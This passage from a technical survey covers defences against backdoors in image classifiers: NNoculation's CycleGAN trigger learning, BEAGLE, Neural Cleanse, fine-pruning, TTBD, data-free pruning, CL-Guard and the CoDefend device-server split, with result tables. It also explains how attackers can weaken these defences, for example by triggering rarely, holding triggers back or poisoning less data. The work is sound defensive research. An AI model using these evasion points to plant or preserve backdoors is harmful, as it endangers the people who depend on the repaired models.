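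*BaDExpert* (2023) reverses the comparison. The defender builds a second model that keeps the backdoor but has lost much of its ability to do the normal task. The device rejects inputs on which this "backdoor expert" and the suspect model agree, since both give a triggered input the target label. The method also retrains a third model on clean data so that it behaves roughly opposite to the expert, and uses the expert's and the third model's confidence to decide which inputs to reject. BaDExpert detects triggered inputs but does not repair the model, though the rejected inputs could fill a quarantine set in the same way.

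### Learning to add the trigger

The defender now has a set of clean images and another set in which most images contain the trigger, but the images are not paired. A camera that photographed a sign with a sticker on it did not also photograph the sign from the same spot without the sticker. The defender therefore cannot learn the trigger simply by comparing each triggered image with a clean version of it.

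Veldanda and colleagues first tried averaging each set and subtracting one average from the other. This recovered triggers that add a fixed pattern at a fixed position, because averaging blurs everything else. It worked poorly when the position varied, because averaging then blurs the trigger too.

They switched to CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, developed for tasks such as turning photographs of horses into zebras. It needs only two unordered collections of images. Call the clean images $X$ and the quarantined images $Y$. CycleGAN trains four networks together:

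- a generator $G$ that turns clean images into quarantined-looking ones
- a generator $F$ that does the reverse
- a discriminator $D_Y$ that estimates the probability that an image really comes from $Y$
- a discriminator $D_X$ that does the same for $X$

The adversarial loss for $G$ and $D_Y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log D_Y(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1 - D_Y(G(x))\right)\right]$$

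where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to make this value large and $G$ to make it small. If $D_Y$ gives real quarantined images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the value is $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 = -0.33$. If $G$ improves until $D_Y$ can only guess and gives everything 0.5, the value drops to $-1.39$. If most quarantined faces wear sunglasses, $D_Y$ can easily spot a generated face without them, so $G$ has to learn to draw sunglasses. (In practice, Zhu and colleagues use squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes training more stable.)

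This loss compares whole collections, which is why it needs no pairs. For the same reason, it doesn't require $G(x)$ to have anything to do with $x$. A generator could turn every clean face into some other person in sunglasses and score perfectly. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this by requiring that each generator can undo the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1\right]$$

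Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. If $G$ replaced one person with another, $F$ would have a hard time recovering the original face. The easiest solution is usually to keep the face and change only what distinguishes the two collections. The full objective adds the losses, with $\lambda = 10$ in the original work:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

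Zhu and colleagues tested each loss by training networks to turn street photographs into maps that label every pixel as road, building and so on. The network trained with both losses labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 10% for the cycle loss alone and 53% for the adversarial loss alone. However, the network trained with only the adversarial loss produced the same map for every photograph.

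Preserving the content matters more for unlearning than for art, because each generated image keeps the label of the clean image it came from. If $G$ turned a stop sign into a speed-limit sign with a Post-it note, the defender would train the model on a wrong label. The cycle loss makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two generators can swap classes consistently and still reverse each other's changes. Zhu and colleagues saw CycleGAN swap the labels for trees and buildings.

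### What clean images in the quarantine set teach the generator

CycleGAN learns the target style from every image in the quarantine set. If 58% of those images are clean, $D_Y$ tends to accept a generated face without sunglasses, and $F$ can trivially recover a face that was left unchanged. Training may therefore lead the generator to add the trigger to only some images, or to add it faintly.

The clean images in the set are also unusual, since they are the ones on which noise training changed the model's prediction. They may be blurred or dark, or come more often from classes that the repaired copy recognises less well. The generator can learn these traits along with the trigger. Retraining on the resulting images would probably do little harm, because their labels are correct and the process resembles ordinary training on degraded images, but it would not help to remove the backdoor.

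The published examples fit this account. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, the generator began to add it properly once 6% of the images in the stream contained it, and did so more reliably as that share increased. By the formula above, triggered faces could make up about half of the quarantine set at 6%. A person could sort a set of 200 images by hand, which would help with visible triggers but not with nearly invisible ones.

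### Retraining and results

In the last stage, the defender retrains both models on the clean images and the generated ones, which amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \ell\left(f_\theta(x),\, y\right) + \ell\left(f_\theta(G(x)),\, y\right)$$

where $y$ is now the correct label of $x$ and $\ell$ measures the error. The model learns to give the same correct answer with and without the trigger. Because the target label appears nowhere, the procedure also suits all-to-all attacks and models with several targets.

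Veldanda and colleagues started training CycleGAN after collecting 200 quarantined images, which they used along with 500 clean ones. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, the first stage took tens of minutes and CycleGAN took about five hours. The two models could stay in service during this time. In the main experiments, 20% of the incoming images contained the trigger.

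| Trigger | Images | CA before | ASR before | ASR after first stage | CA at the end | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all pattern | Digits | 97.76% | 95.91% | 0% | 96.21% | 0% |
| Red square and yellow triangle together | Photographs | 87.71% | 99.9% | 4.36% | 84.14% | 2.31% |
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 95.46% | 99.82% | 13.37% | 93.01% | 0% |
| Image filter | Traffic signs | 95.08% | 90.06% | 3.28% | 92.3% | 3.24% |
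| Sunglasses | Faces | 97.89% | 99.98% | 35.22% | 92.03% | 0% |
| Lipstick | Faces | 97.19% | 91.51% | 32.34% | 93.15% | 0% |
| Three triggers, one target | Faces | 95.84% | 92.2% to 100% | 0% to 36.5% | 92.37% | 0% to 1.86% |
| Three triggers, three targets | Faces | 95.93% | 91.4% to 100% | 7.1% to 30% | 91.48% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Red square | ImageNet | 71.88% | 100% | 43.45% | 68.27% | 0% |

Every backdoor ended with an ASR below 4%, while CA fell by 1.55 to 5.86 points. ImageNet was the hardest test of scale, with 1,000 classes and a 121-layer network. In that test, the backdoor still worked on more than two in five triggered images in the repaired copy. The last stage removed it completely and lowered CA by another 0.9 points.

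STRIP missed the Post-it note trigger on at least nine in ten signs. Noise training reduced the trigger's ASR from 99.82% to 13.37% and CA from 95.46% to 92.9%. The models before and after noise training disagreed on at least 86% of triggered signs, so if a fifth of the stream carried the trigger, up to 89% of the quarantine set could show the note. Averaging had failed because the note's position varied, but CycleGAN still learned to add the note. Retraining reduced the ASR to 0% and left CA at 93.01%.

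However, some rows give little evidence about the generator. The first stage had already removed the all-to-all backdoor, and the last stage changed almost nothing for the filter. For the trigger that slightly warps the image, Veldanda and colleagues report an ASR of 0% on digits and traffic signs both after the first stage and at the end. It therefore remains unclear whether CycleGAN can learn a warp. There is reason to doubt it, because Zhu and colleagues had little success with changes of shape. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, CycleGAN barely altered the pictures.

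### How often the attacker has to strike

If a fifth of the images in the stream carried the sunglasses trigger, collecting the 200 disagreements needed to train CycleGAN would take up to about 1,260 images. About 250 of those would carry the trigger, and the repaired copy would give roughly 88 of them the attacker's label before training began. Attacks would continue to succeed at that rate during the five hours of training.

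The defence works less well against an attacker who uses the trigger rarely. In the sunglasses case, the final ASR came close to zero only when more than about 4% of the stream was triggered. Veldanda and colleagues argue that the attacker still gains little, because triggering few inputs yields few successful attacks and triggering many leads to a repair. They multiply the ASR by the share of triggered inputs and find that the product stays small. This measure is sensible if the damage grows with the number of misread images, but not if one success is enough, as with a door lock.

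The final result also depends on how well the first stage repairs the model. The researchers' tests only partly support their claim that the later stages are useful even when the first stage barely lowers the ASR. When they used ordinary retraining in the first stage, the final ASR was 4.82% for sunglasses, 14.52% for lipstick and 74.54% for the Post-it note. The Post-it backdoor had survived almost intact in the repaired copy, so few triggered signs would have reached the quarantine set.

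An attacker with several triggers can hold some back. Veldanda and colleagues tested this on the face network with three triggers and three targets. They first sent faces with lipstick or coloured eyebrows. One round of retraining reduced the ASR of both triggers to 0%, but sunglasses, which were not in the generator's training data, still worked on 6.67% of faces. After a second round with captured sunglasses, the ASR of all three was 0% and CA was 91.31%, down from 95.93% originally. The attacker can therefore use each new trigger until the next repair, and each repair may reduce accuracy a little more.

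### How much clean data the method uses

CycleGAN trains on 500 clean images, but the first and last stages use the whole validation set. The validation sets had about 11,500 images for faces (nine for each of 1,283 people), 3,870 for traffic signs and 25,000 for ImageNet. A device owner with a few hundred images has far less data than these stages used.

Veldanda and colleagues repeated four of the tests with smaller validation sets. With a quarter of the data, the results were as follows.

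| Trigger | Clean images, approximate | ASR after first stage | CA at the end | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 2,600 | 87.37% | 85.58% | 33.71% |
| Lipstick | 2,600 | 70.46% | 88.41% | 3.84% |
| Post-it note | 970 | 36.79% | 91.09% | 5.19% |
| Red square, ImageNet | 6,250 | 65.86% | 66.47% | 0% |

The number of images per class seems to matter more than the total. The face network had about two images of each person and lost up to 12 points of CA, while the traffic-sign network had about 22 per class and lost around four points. The final ASR for sunglasses was 11.12% with half of the face images and 2.31% with three quarters. A network with few classes might therefore need only a few hundred images, but none of these tests used so few.

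### Separating each captured input into image and trigger

A limited search found no independent retest of NNoculation and no later method that uses a diffusion model in place of CycleGAN. The closest replacement is *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which needs only ten captured inputs. It splits each one into a clean image and a trigger, using a generator already trained to produce realistic images of the right kind.

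They describe a triggered image as a mixture of a clean image $x$ and a trigger $t$:

$$x \oplus t = x \cdot (1 - m) + t \cdot m$$

The mask $m$ gives the weight of the trigger $t$ at each pixel, from 0 to 1. If a pixel has the value 100 in the clean image and 200 in the trigger, and $m$ is 0.3, its value in the triggered image is $100 \times 0.7 + 200 \times 0.3 = 130$. Someone who knows $t$ and $m$ can recover the original value as $(130 - 60)/0.7 = 100$. Under an opaque sticker, $m$ is 1 and nothing of the original pixel is left, so the generator has to fill it in from the surrounding pixels.

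The defender knows none of these values at first, so the procedure starts with a rough guess at the trigger. It subtracts this guess from the captured image and uses the generator to turn the noisy remainder into a realistic picture. Subtracting this picture from the captured image gives a better estimate of the trigger, and the cycle repeats. Four checks guide the search. The suspect model must give the recovered picture its true label, and it must give the target label both to that picture and to other clean images when the trigger is added. The recovered picture combined with the trigger must also resemble the captured image.

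For warps and filters, Cheng and colleagues use a second description of the trigger, in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The defender tries both descriptions and keeps the one that works better. The second description covers the kind of trigger that the NNoculation experiments leave uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues used the recovered triggers to unlearn ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data. The average ASR fell from 99.3% to 4.8%, and CA fell from 91.4% to 88.1%. Retraining on the same clean data without the triggers left an ASR of 28.4%. The recovered trigger helped most against a backdoor that imitates a reflection in glass, where retraining left an ASR of 94.4% without the recovered trigger and 13.6% with it. For the warping trigger, the ASR was 17.9% without it and 1.5% with it.

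BEAGLE needs fewer captured inputs than NNoculation but more information about them. The defender must supply each input's correct label and the attack's target label, and the method assumes that all the inputs from one model exploit the same backdoor. It also needs a suitable pre-trained generator. Such generators are available for faces and common photographs, but a factory that monitors vibration would have to build one.

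Both approaches assume that a trigger has a form the defender can learn from examples. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) notes that triggers become harder to reconstruct as attackers move to ones that vary between inputs or look like natural phenomena.

### Using captured inputs without rebuilding the trigger

Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, skip the reconstruction. They take a batch of 100 unlabelled inputs, ten of them triggered, and use it to find and switch off the neurons that carry the backdoor. The defender needs no clean images. The method works in two steps:

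1. For each input, the defender switches off the neurons that respond to it most strongly and counts how many predictions in the batch change. Removing backdoor neurons changes the labels of the other triggered inputs as well, so triggered inputs tend to get higher counts. The defender keeps the six highest.
2. The defender then switches off neurons in many random orders and records how much each one contributes, on average, to the attacker's label on the six inputs and to the model's original labels on the whole batch. Game theorists call this average contribution the Shapley value. The defender permanently removes neurons that matter a lot for the first and little for the second.

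On CIFAR-10, with seven backdoors, the average ASR fell from 88.2% to 2.3% and CA from 92.3% to 89.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 99.0% to 2.1%, but CA dropped from 54.3% to 50.1%. NNoculation had already repaired a model at test time, but Guan and colleagues say that no earlier method had done so, and they don't compare their method with NNoculation.

The method also works against fairly rare attacks. When only 1% of inputs contained the trigger, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and used TeCo as a second detector. The average attack success rate fell to 5.7%, but clean accuracy fell by almost eight points, to 84.5%.

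The procedure always selects the most suspicious inputs, even from a batch that contains no triggered ones. When Guan and colleagues selected inputs at random, CA fell to 83.7% and the ASR was still 65.2%, which suggests that running this repair on a schedule could damage a healthy model. The defender therefore needs some evidence of an attack first.

Other methods change the retraining step and could use the inputs in a quarantine set. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes the model on triggered data to isolate the parameter changes associated with the trigger, so that the defender can target the backdoor and leave other knowledge intact. One of its two settings assumes that the defender has a small set of inputs with the true trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains the model to give the same prediction, and to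 form similar internal features, with and without a trigger. It also penalises large changes to the original parameters, which should help to preserve accuracy. The defender must supply the distribution from which the method draws triggers, and a generator trained on captured inputs could provide it.

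## Other ways to repair a backdoored model

A defender who has captured few or no triggered inputs can still look for the backdoor in the model itself. The methods for this all need white-box access. Some also use thousands of clean examples, one uses a single batch of unlabelled inputs, and a few use no data.

### Searching for the trigger with clean images

In a backdoored network, one small pattern is enough to move any input to the target label. Moving every input to some other label should take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a test on this difference in 2019. For each label $y_t$, the defender searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that solve

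$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\left(y_t,\ f\big((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta\big)\right) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

As in BEAGLE, the mask sets how much the pattern replaces the image at each pixel. The first term is small when the network gives the label $y_t$ to the clean images $X$ with the pattern added. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images while staying small.

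The defender then compares the sizes $s_k$ of the patterns for all labels, using an anomaly index:

$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median of the distances $|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|$. The test flags a label if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose the patterns for a network's five labels have 15, 60, 65, 70 and 80 pixels. The median is 65, the distances from it are 50, 5, 0, 5 and 15, and their median is 5. The first label has an index of 50/7.4, or 6.7, so the test flags it. The last label has an index of 2.02, but the test doesn't flag it because an unusually large pattern isn't a sign of a backdoor.

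To repair the network, the defender uses the recovered pattern to make it unlearn the backdoor, as NNoculation does with images from CycleGAN. Wang and colleagues retrained for one pass through 10% of the original training data, with the pattern added to a fifth of those images. For the 65-person face network, they used all the training data. The last column shows the results of the same retraining without the pattern.

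| Images and trigger | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after | ASR, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 98.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 96.5% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces of 1,283 people, white square | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces of 65 people, white square | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
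| Faces of 2,622 people, square | 70.8% | 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces of 2,622 people, watermark | 71.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

The test flagged all six networks and none of their clean counterparts. It also flagged 23 harmless labels in the 1,283-person network. If the sizes of harmless patterns followed a normal curve, about 29 of 1,283 would cross the threshold by chance, although the clean version of that network produced no flags. Unlearning the harmless labels as well reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

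Attackers had made the last two networks by modifying a finished model, using triggers designed to activate particular neurons strongly. For these networks, the recovered pattern looked nothing like the real trigger. The pattern for the square trigger covered 311 pixels instead of 3,481 and lay elsewhere in the image. Unlearning still worked, but removing neurons did not. After Wang and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern, the pattern worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who had never seen the real trigger would know only the first figure and might conclude that the repair had worked.

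On a Titan X graphics card, the search took 14.6 seconds per label for the 1,283-person network, or 5.2 hours in total. Abandoning unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. At the same speed, a sensor network with ten labels would take about two and a half minutes, but the full search on the largest networks could take up to 17 days.

An attacker can avoid the outlier test by making the target label's pattern less unusual. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the test missed white squares larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The search still recovered those triggers, so a cautious defender can skip the outlier test and unlearn the pattern for every label. With triggers for all 43 labels, this lowered the average ASR to 2.83%.

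That solution does not work against all-to-all attacks, because no planted pattern sends every input to the same class. Finding source-specific triggers requires a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a model with 43 labels.

The mask also represents some triggers poorly. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) retested the repair on ten CIFAR-10 backdoors with 1% of the clean data. The ASR fell to 9.5% for a patch and 8.9% for a blended pattern. It was still 32.8% for faint stripes, 38.4% for a trigger that varies between images, and 97.6% for one that makes tiny changes to pixel values.

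### Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, avoid reconstructing the trigger. They start from the observation that ordinary backdoors tend to use neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean validation set through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
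2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure CA after each removal.
3. Stop when CA has dropped by a chosen amount, about four percentage points in the experiments.
4. Retrain what remains on clean data.

Retraining without pruning often fails because each training step changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. A neuron that outputs zero for every clean input has no effect on the error, so its parameters stay as the attacker left them.

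Pruning without retraining is also vulnerable to an attacker who expects it and trains the network to process clean and triggered inputs with the same neurons, leaving the inactive ones as decoys. On a speech network, pruning enough to protect against this attack as well as against the ordinary backdoor would have lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points instead of four. Retraining does change the neurons that respond to clean inputs, so combining it with pruning can handle both attacks.

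| Task | Attack | ASR before | ASR, retraining only | ASR, fine-pruning | CA before | CA, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Faces, sunglasses | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Spoken digits, noise | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Spoken digits, noise | Prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
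| Traffic signs, Post-it note | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 87.4% |

The speech backdoor was an all-to-all attack that changed each digit's label to the next digit, so fine-pruning does not depend on a single target label. For the traffic-sign figures, ASR is instead the relative loss of accuracy caused by the trigger, because the attacker wanted any wrong label.

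Retraining alone completely removed the sunglasses backdoor here, but in the tests by Veldanda and colleagues, it left a similar backdoor with an ASR of 98.14%. The effectiveness of retraining evidently depends heavily on the details of the attacker's training and the defender's retraining.

Guan, Liang and He (*Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*) and Xiao, Huang and colleagues (*CL-Guard*) later retested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, with the same network design and the default settings of a shared benchmark. The table shows the remaining ASR and, in brackets, the share of training images the attacker had poisoned.

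| Trigger | Guan and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 51.5% (1%) | 1.0% (10%) |
| Blended picture | 94.1% (1%) | 5.6% (10%) |
| Faint stripes | 94.6% (1%) | 42.2% (10%) |
| Trigger that adapts to the image | 82.1% (1%) | 12.6% (10%) |
| Slight warping | 0.2% (10%) | 1.0% (10%) |

The results agree only for warping, the one trigger for which both groups used the same poisoning rate. Xiao and colleagues suggest that poisoning fewer images produces fewer backdoor neurons, which are harder to remove by pruning inactive neurons. If so, an attacker can weaken fine-pruning by poisoning less data.

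However, the poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation. Both groups poisoned 10% of the data on Tiny ImageNet, yet the patch's ASR after fine-pruning was 99.9% in one test and 25.4% in the other. Some of the gap may be because Guan and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the clean training data, while Xiao and colleagues gave 10%.

The pruning stage only requires running the network, so it takes little computation. Liu and colleagues retrained the networks they tested in a few minutes on a cluster with data-centre graphics cards. They did not try it on a small device.

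### Repairing from one batch of unlabelled inputs

TTBD, the test-time method of Guan and colleagues described earlier, needs only 100 unlabelled inputs, some of them triggered. After selecting the most suspicious ones, it chooses the neurons to remove by their Shapley values, where $\pi$ is a random order of removal:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

$S_\pi^i$ contains the neurons that come after neuron $i$ in the order, so they are still in place when the defender removes $i$. $V$ is the attack success rate of the remaining network.

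The averaging helps when several neurons can do the same job. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to carry the backdoor. Removing only one has no effect, so testing neurons individually would miss both. When neurons are removed in a random order, the first of the two scores zero and the second scores 100 percentage points, so each averages 50.

Computing the exact average for thousands of neurons would take too long. Guan and colleagues instead remove neurons in 40 random orders, stopping each one when the network's performance collapses. If each order lasts 50 removals, this takes 2,000 runs of the test inputs. The method needs no gradients, so a device would not need training software. However, the main paper doesn't report running times or a test on a device.

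The full method, which chooses neurons by Shapley value, left an average ASR of 2.3% on CIFAR-10. Choosing neurons by the strength of their response, with the same suspicious inputs, left 16.4%.

The method's own detector was also more reliable than TeCo. On VGG19, an older convolutional design, TeCo did no better than guessing, and repairs based on its choices left an ASR of 65.6%. With the new detector, ASR fell from 85.4% to 2.6% and CA from 89.9% to 87.6%. The method worked equally well with a batch of 50 inputs, five of them triggered, far fewer than the 200 quarantined images used by NNoculation.

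### Repairing with little or no data

The owner of an IoT device may have no suitable data. *A New Data-Free Backdoor Removal Method via Adversarial Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Both start as copies of the backdoored model, and the teacher stays fixed.

Two generators with the same design supply the training inputs, so the student trains on some samples that look clean and others that look triggered. During distillation, the method shuffles channels (the separate feature maps that each layer passes on) to disrupt what the teacher has learned about the trigger. It alternates between updating the generators and the student.

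The abstract reports tests against five attacks on two datasets and claims better results than existing methods, but gives no ASR or CA figures. It presents the method as meant for edge devices but doesn't mention running it on one. Training two generators and a student is more plausible on a server. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed adversarial distillation to erase backdoors without data.

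*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* describes a much cheaper approach that examines only the parameters. If a channel computes a weighted sum with weights $w$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$|w\cdot x - w\cdot x'| \le \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_2$$

A small trigger can therefore change the channel's output strongly only if the weights are large. The method calculates an upper bound of this kind for every channel and removes the suspicious channels. Because it generates no inputs and does no training, it is the most plausible of these methods for a device to run by itself.

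*A Lightweight Pruning for Mitigating Neural Network Backdoor on Edge*, a poster by Taveira, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents ALobot, another pruning method, designed specifically for edge devices. ALobot removes neurons that contribute a lot to telling classes apart but little to consistency within a class. Measuring this presumably takes some labelled inputs. The poster applies the term "data-free" to attacks that exploit redundant paths in a network, not to ALobot.

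ALobot changes only a twentieth as many parameters as pruning by weight size, but in its initial results the ASR fell by just 2% to 8%. A backdoor that nearly always worked before the repair would still work on more than nine in ten triggered inputs. The abstract doesn't mention a test on a device either.

DISTIL uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a search over individual pixels, as in Neural Cleanse, often finds adversarial noise that would fool a clean network too. Their method instead uses the suspect classifier to steer each step of a pre-trained diffusion model:

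$$\tilde\mu = \mu + \Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log\frac{f(y^{\mathrm{tar}}\mid x_t)}{f(y^{\mathrm{src}}\mid x_t)} + \lambda_1\eta_t$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the diffusion model would normally use for its next step from the image $x_t$. The gradient pushes the image towards the target label and away from the source label. The random term $\eta_t$ disrupts patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. The defender adds the finished pattern to other images and measures how much their predictions change. A large change suggests a backdoor.

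Restricting the search in this way appears to help. On the hardest set of models from TrojAI, a public benchmark, DISTIL correctly classified 80.4% as clean or backdoored, compared with 57.4% when it searched the pixels directly.

Reconstructing the triggers requires no clean data, but repairing the model does. Mirzaei and colleagues retrained the models with the recovered triggers and 1% of the clean data, about 500 images for CIFAR-10. Averaged over ten backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 8.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.0%. The best older method in the comparison lowered the attack success rate to 10.5%, so the improvement was small.

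According to the supplement to *DISTIL* (2025), the search took from about four minutes to 14.4 hours per model on an RTX A5000 graphics card, and was slowest for models with many classes. A faster version, which tries one source label for each target, took at most 12 minutes. It was two to six percentage points less accurate in the researchers' results, although they say it detects backdoors equally well.

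### Whether the repair lasts

A low ASR straight after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. A backdoor needs neurons that recognise the trigger and connections from them to the target label. Retraining may weaken those connections almost to zero but leave the neurons intact. If later training strengthens the connections, the trigger works again without the network relearning what it looks like.

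That later training could happen when an owner adapts the model to a new task, or when a device keeps learning from its sensors. Guan and colleagues warn that even a very small share of triggered samples in the retraining data can preserve a backdoor. A device that learns from its own predictions would be especially vulnerable, because any triggered input it still misclassifies as the target label would enter the training data with that label.

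Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that retraining starts from parameters the attacker chose. The attacker can therefore look for parameters from which ordinary training leads to another network with the same backdoor, and the researchers could not rule out that such parameters exist. Adding random noise to the parameters before retraining would help, but enough noise to be certain of erasing the backdoor would amount to training the network from scratch.

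CL-Guard, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is designed to prevent reactivation. The defender uses clean data, 10% of the training set in the main experiments, in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to predictions on clean images, and grade the neurons by importance.
2. Build a critical set from 60% of the neurons. It contains all the most important ones and a selection from the next grade, chosen by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the best accuracy.
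3. Switch off the others and train the critical set on clean images.
4. Train two linked networks together, one sparse and one complete. They share the layers that extract features but have separate final classifiers, and each learns from the other's predictions as well as from the correct labels.

In the last step, the defender uses the complete network to help identify connections worth adding to the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary retraining would spread the critical neurons' role to many other neurons and could reactivate the backdoor. The defender deploys only the sparse network, so the device does not have to run two models.

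Across 11 backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and CA stayed at 92.5%. (The paper reports an average ASR of 2.58%, but its individual results average 2.40%.) Across nine backdoors on Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.1% to 2.1%, and CA fell from 57.2% to 52.5%. The older method with the lowest ASR on CIFAR-10 reduced the ASR to 5.8% there and to 32.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

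The experiments in the main paper measure the ASR when the repair ends and do not train the repaired networks further. They support the claim that CL-Guard avoids reactivation during its own retraining, but they do not show whether the backdoor would return after a later update. An owner who has a captured or reconstructed trigger can test the model with it after every update, which requires no training. A captured trigger is the better check because a reconstructed one can stop working while the real one still succeeds.

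### Comparing the methods

The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 where they exist. Only rows from the same group share test conditions, because the groups used different backdoors, poisoning rates and amounts of clean data. The computing requirements for Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and DISTIL come from tests on other models, and no method's requirements were measured on a thin device.

| Method | Access | Data | CA | ASR | Tested by | Computing cost |
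|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | About 500 clean images | 90.1% → 85.7% | 89.9% → 25.5% | Mirzaei and colleagues | 14.6 s per label on a graphics card, then retraining |
| DISTIL | Gradients | None for the search, about 500 clean images for the repair | 90.1% → 88.0% | 89.9% → 8.6% | Mirzaei and colleagues | 4 minutes to 14.4 hours on a graphics card, then retraining |
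| Fine-pruning | Neuron outputs, gradients | 2,500 clean images | 92.3% → 92.5% | 88.2% → 66.1% | Guan and colleagues | Minutes on data-centre graphics cards |
| TTBD | Neuron outputs | 100 unlabelled images, ten triggered | 92.3% → 89.7% | 88.2% → 2.3% | Guan and colleagues | Many runs of the batch, no retraining |
| Fine-pruning | Neuron outputs, gradients | 5,000 clean images | 92.5% → 92.8% | 97.2% → 23.2% | Xiao and colleagues | Minutes on data-centre graphics cards |
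| CL-Guard | Neuron outputs, gradients | 5,000 clean images | 92.5% → 92.5% | 97.2% → 2.4% | Xiao and colleagues | Retraining, with two linked networks in the last step |
| Self-distillation | Gradients | None | No figure in the abstract | No figure in the abstract | Li and colleagues | Training two generators and a student |
| ALobot | Parameters | Not specified in the abstract | "High", no figure | Reduced by 2% to 8% | Taveira and colleagues | Changes a twentieth as many parameters as norm-based pruning |

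## Dividing detection and repair between a device and an edge server

Most repairs that work well need a graphics card, a large clean dataset or both, and a thin device has neither. An edge server could supply the computing power, but the triggered inputs that reveal the trigger arrive at the device. *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDefend, a system that divides the defence between the two. The device runs STRIP to catch triggered inputs, and the edge server then learns the trigger with CycleGAN and retrains the model.

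### How CoDefend works

1. The device picks 100 images from its clean validation set, with at least one from each class.
2. It runs STRIP on every incoming image, using these 100 for the blends.
3. If it flags anything, it sends the flagged images and the clean validation set to the edge server.
4. The server trains CycleGAN on the two sets, uses it to add the trigger to the clean images, and retrains the model on both versions with the correct labels.

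NNoculation ends with the same kind of repair, but its main experiments used thousands of clean images to make the partly repaired copy. CoDefend used 500 for the whole procedure, which is an advantage for a device owner with little data.

Detection needs only black-box access to the model, but repair needs white-box access. An owner who queries a vendor's online model could therefore use CoDefend only for detection. Liu and colleagues list the whole system as black-box when they compare it with other defences, but this is true only of detection. The clean images must have correct labels, but the flagged ones need none, and neither the device nor the server has to know the target label.

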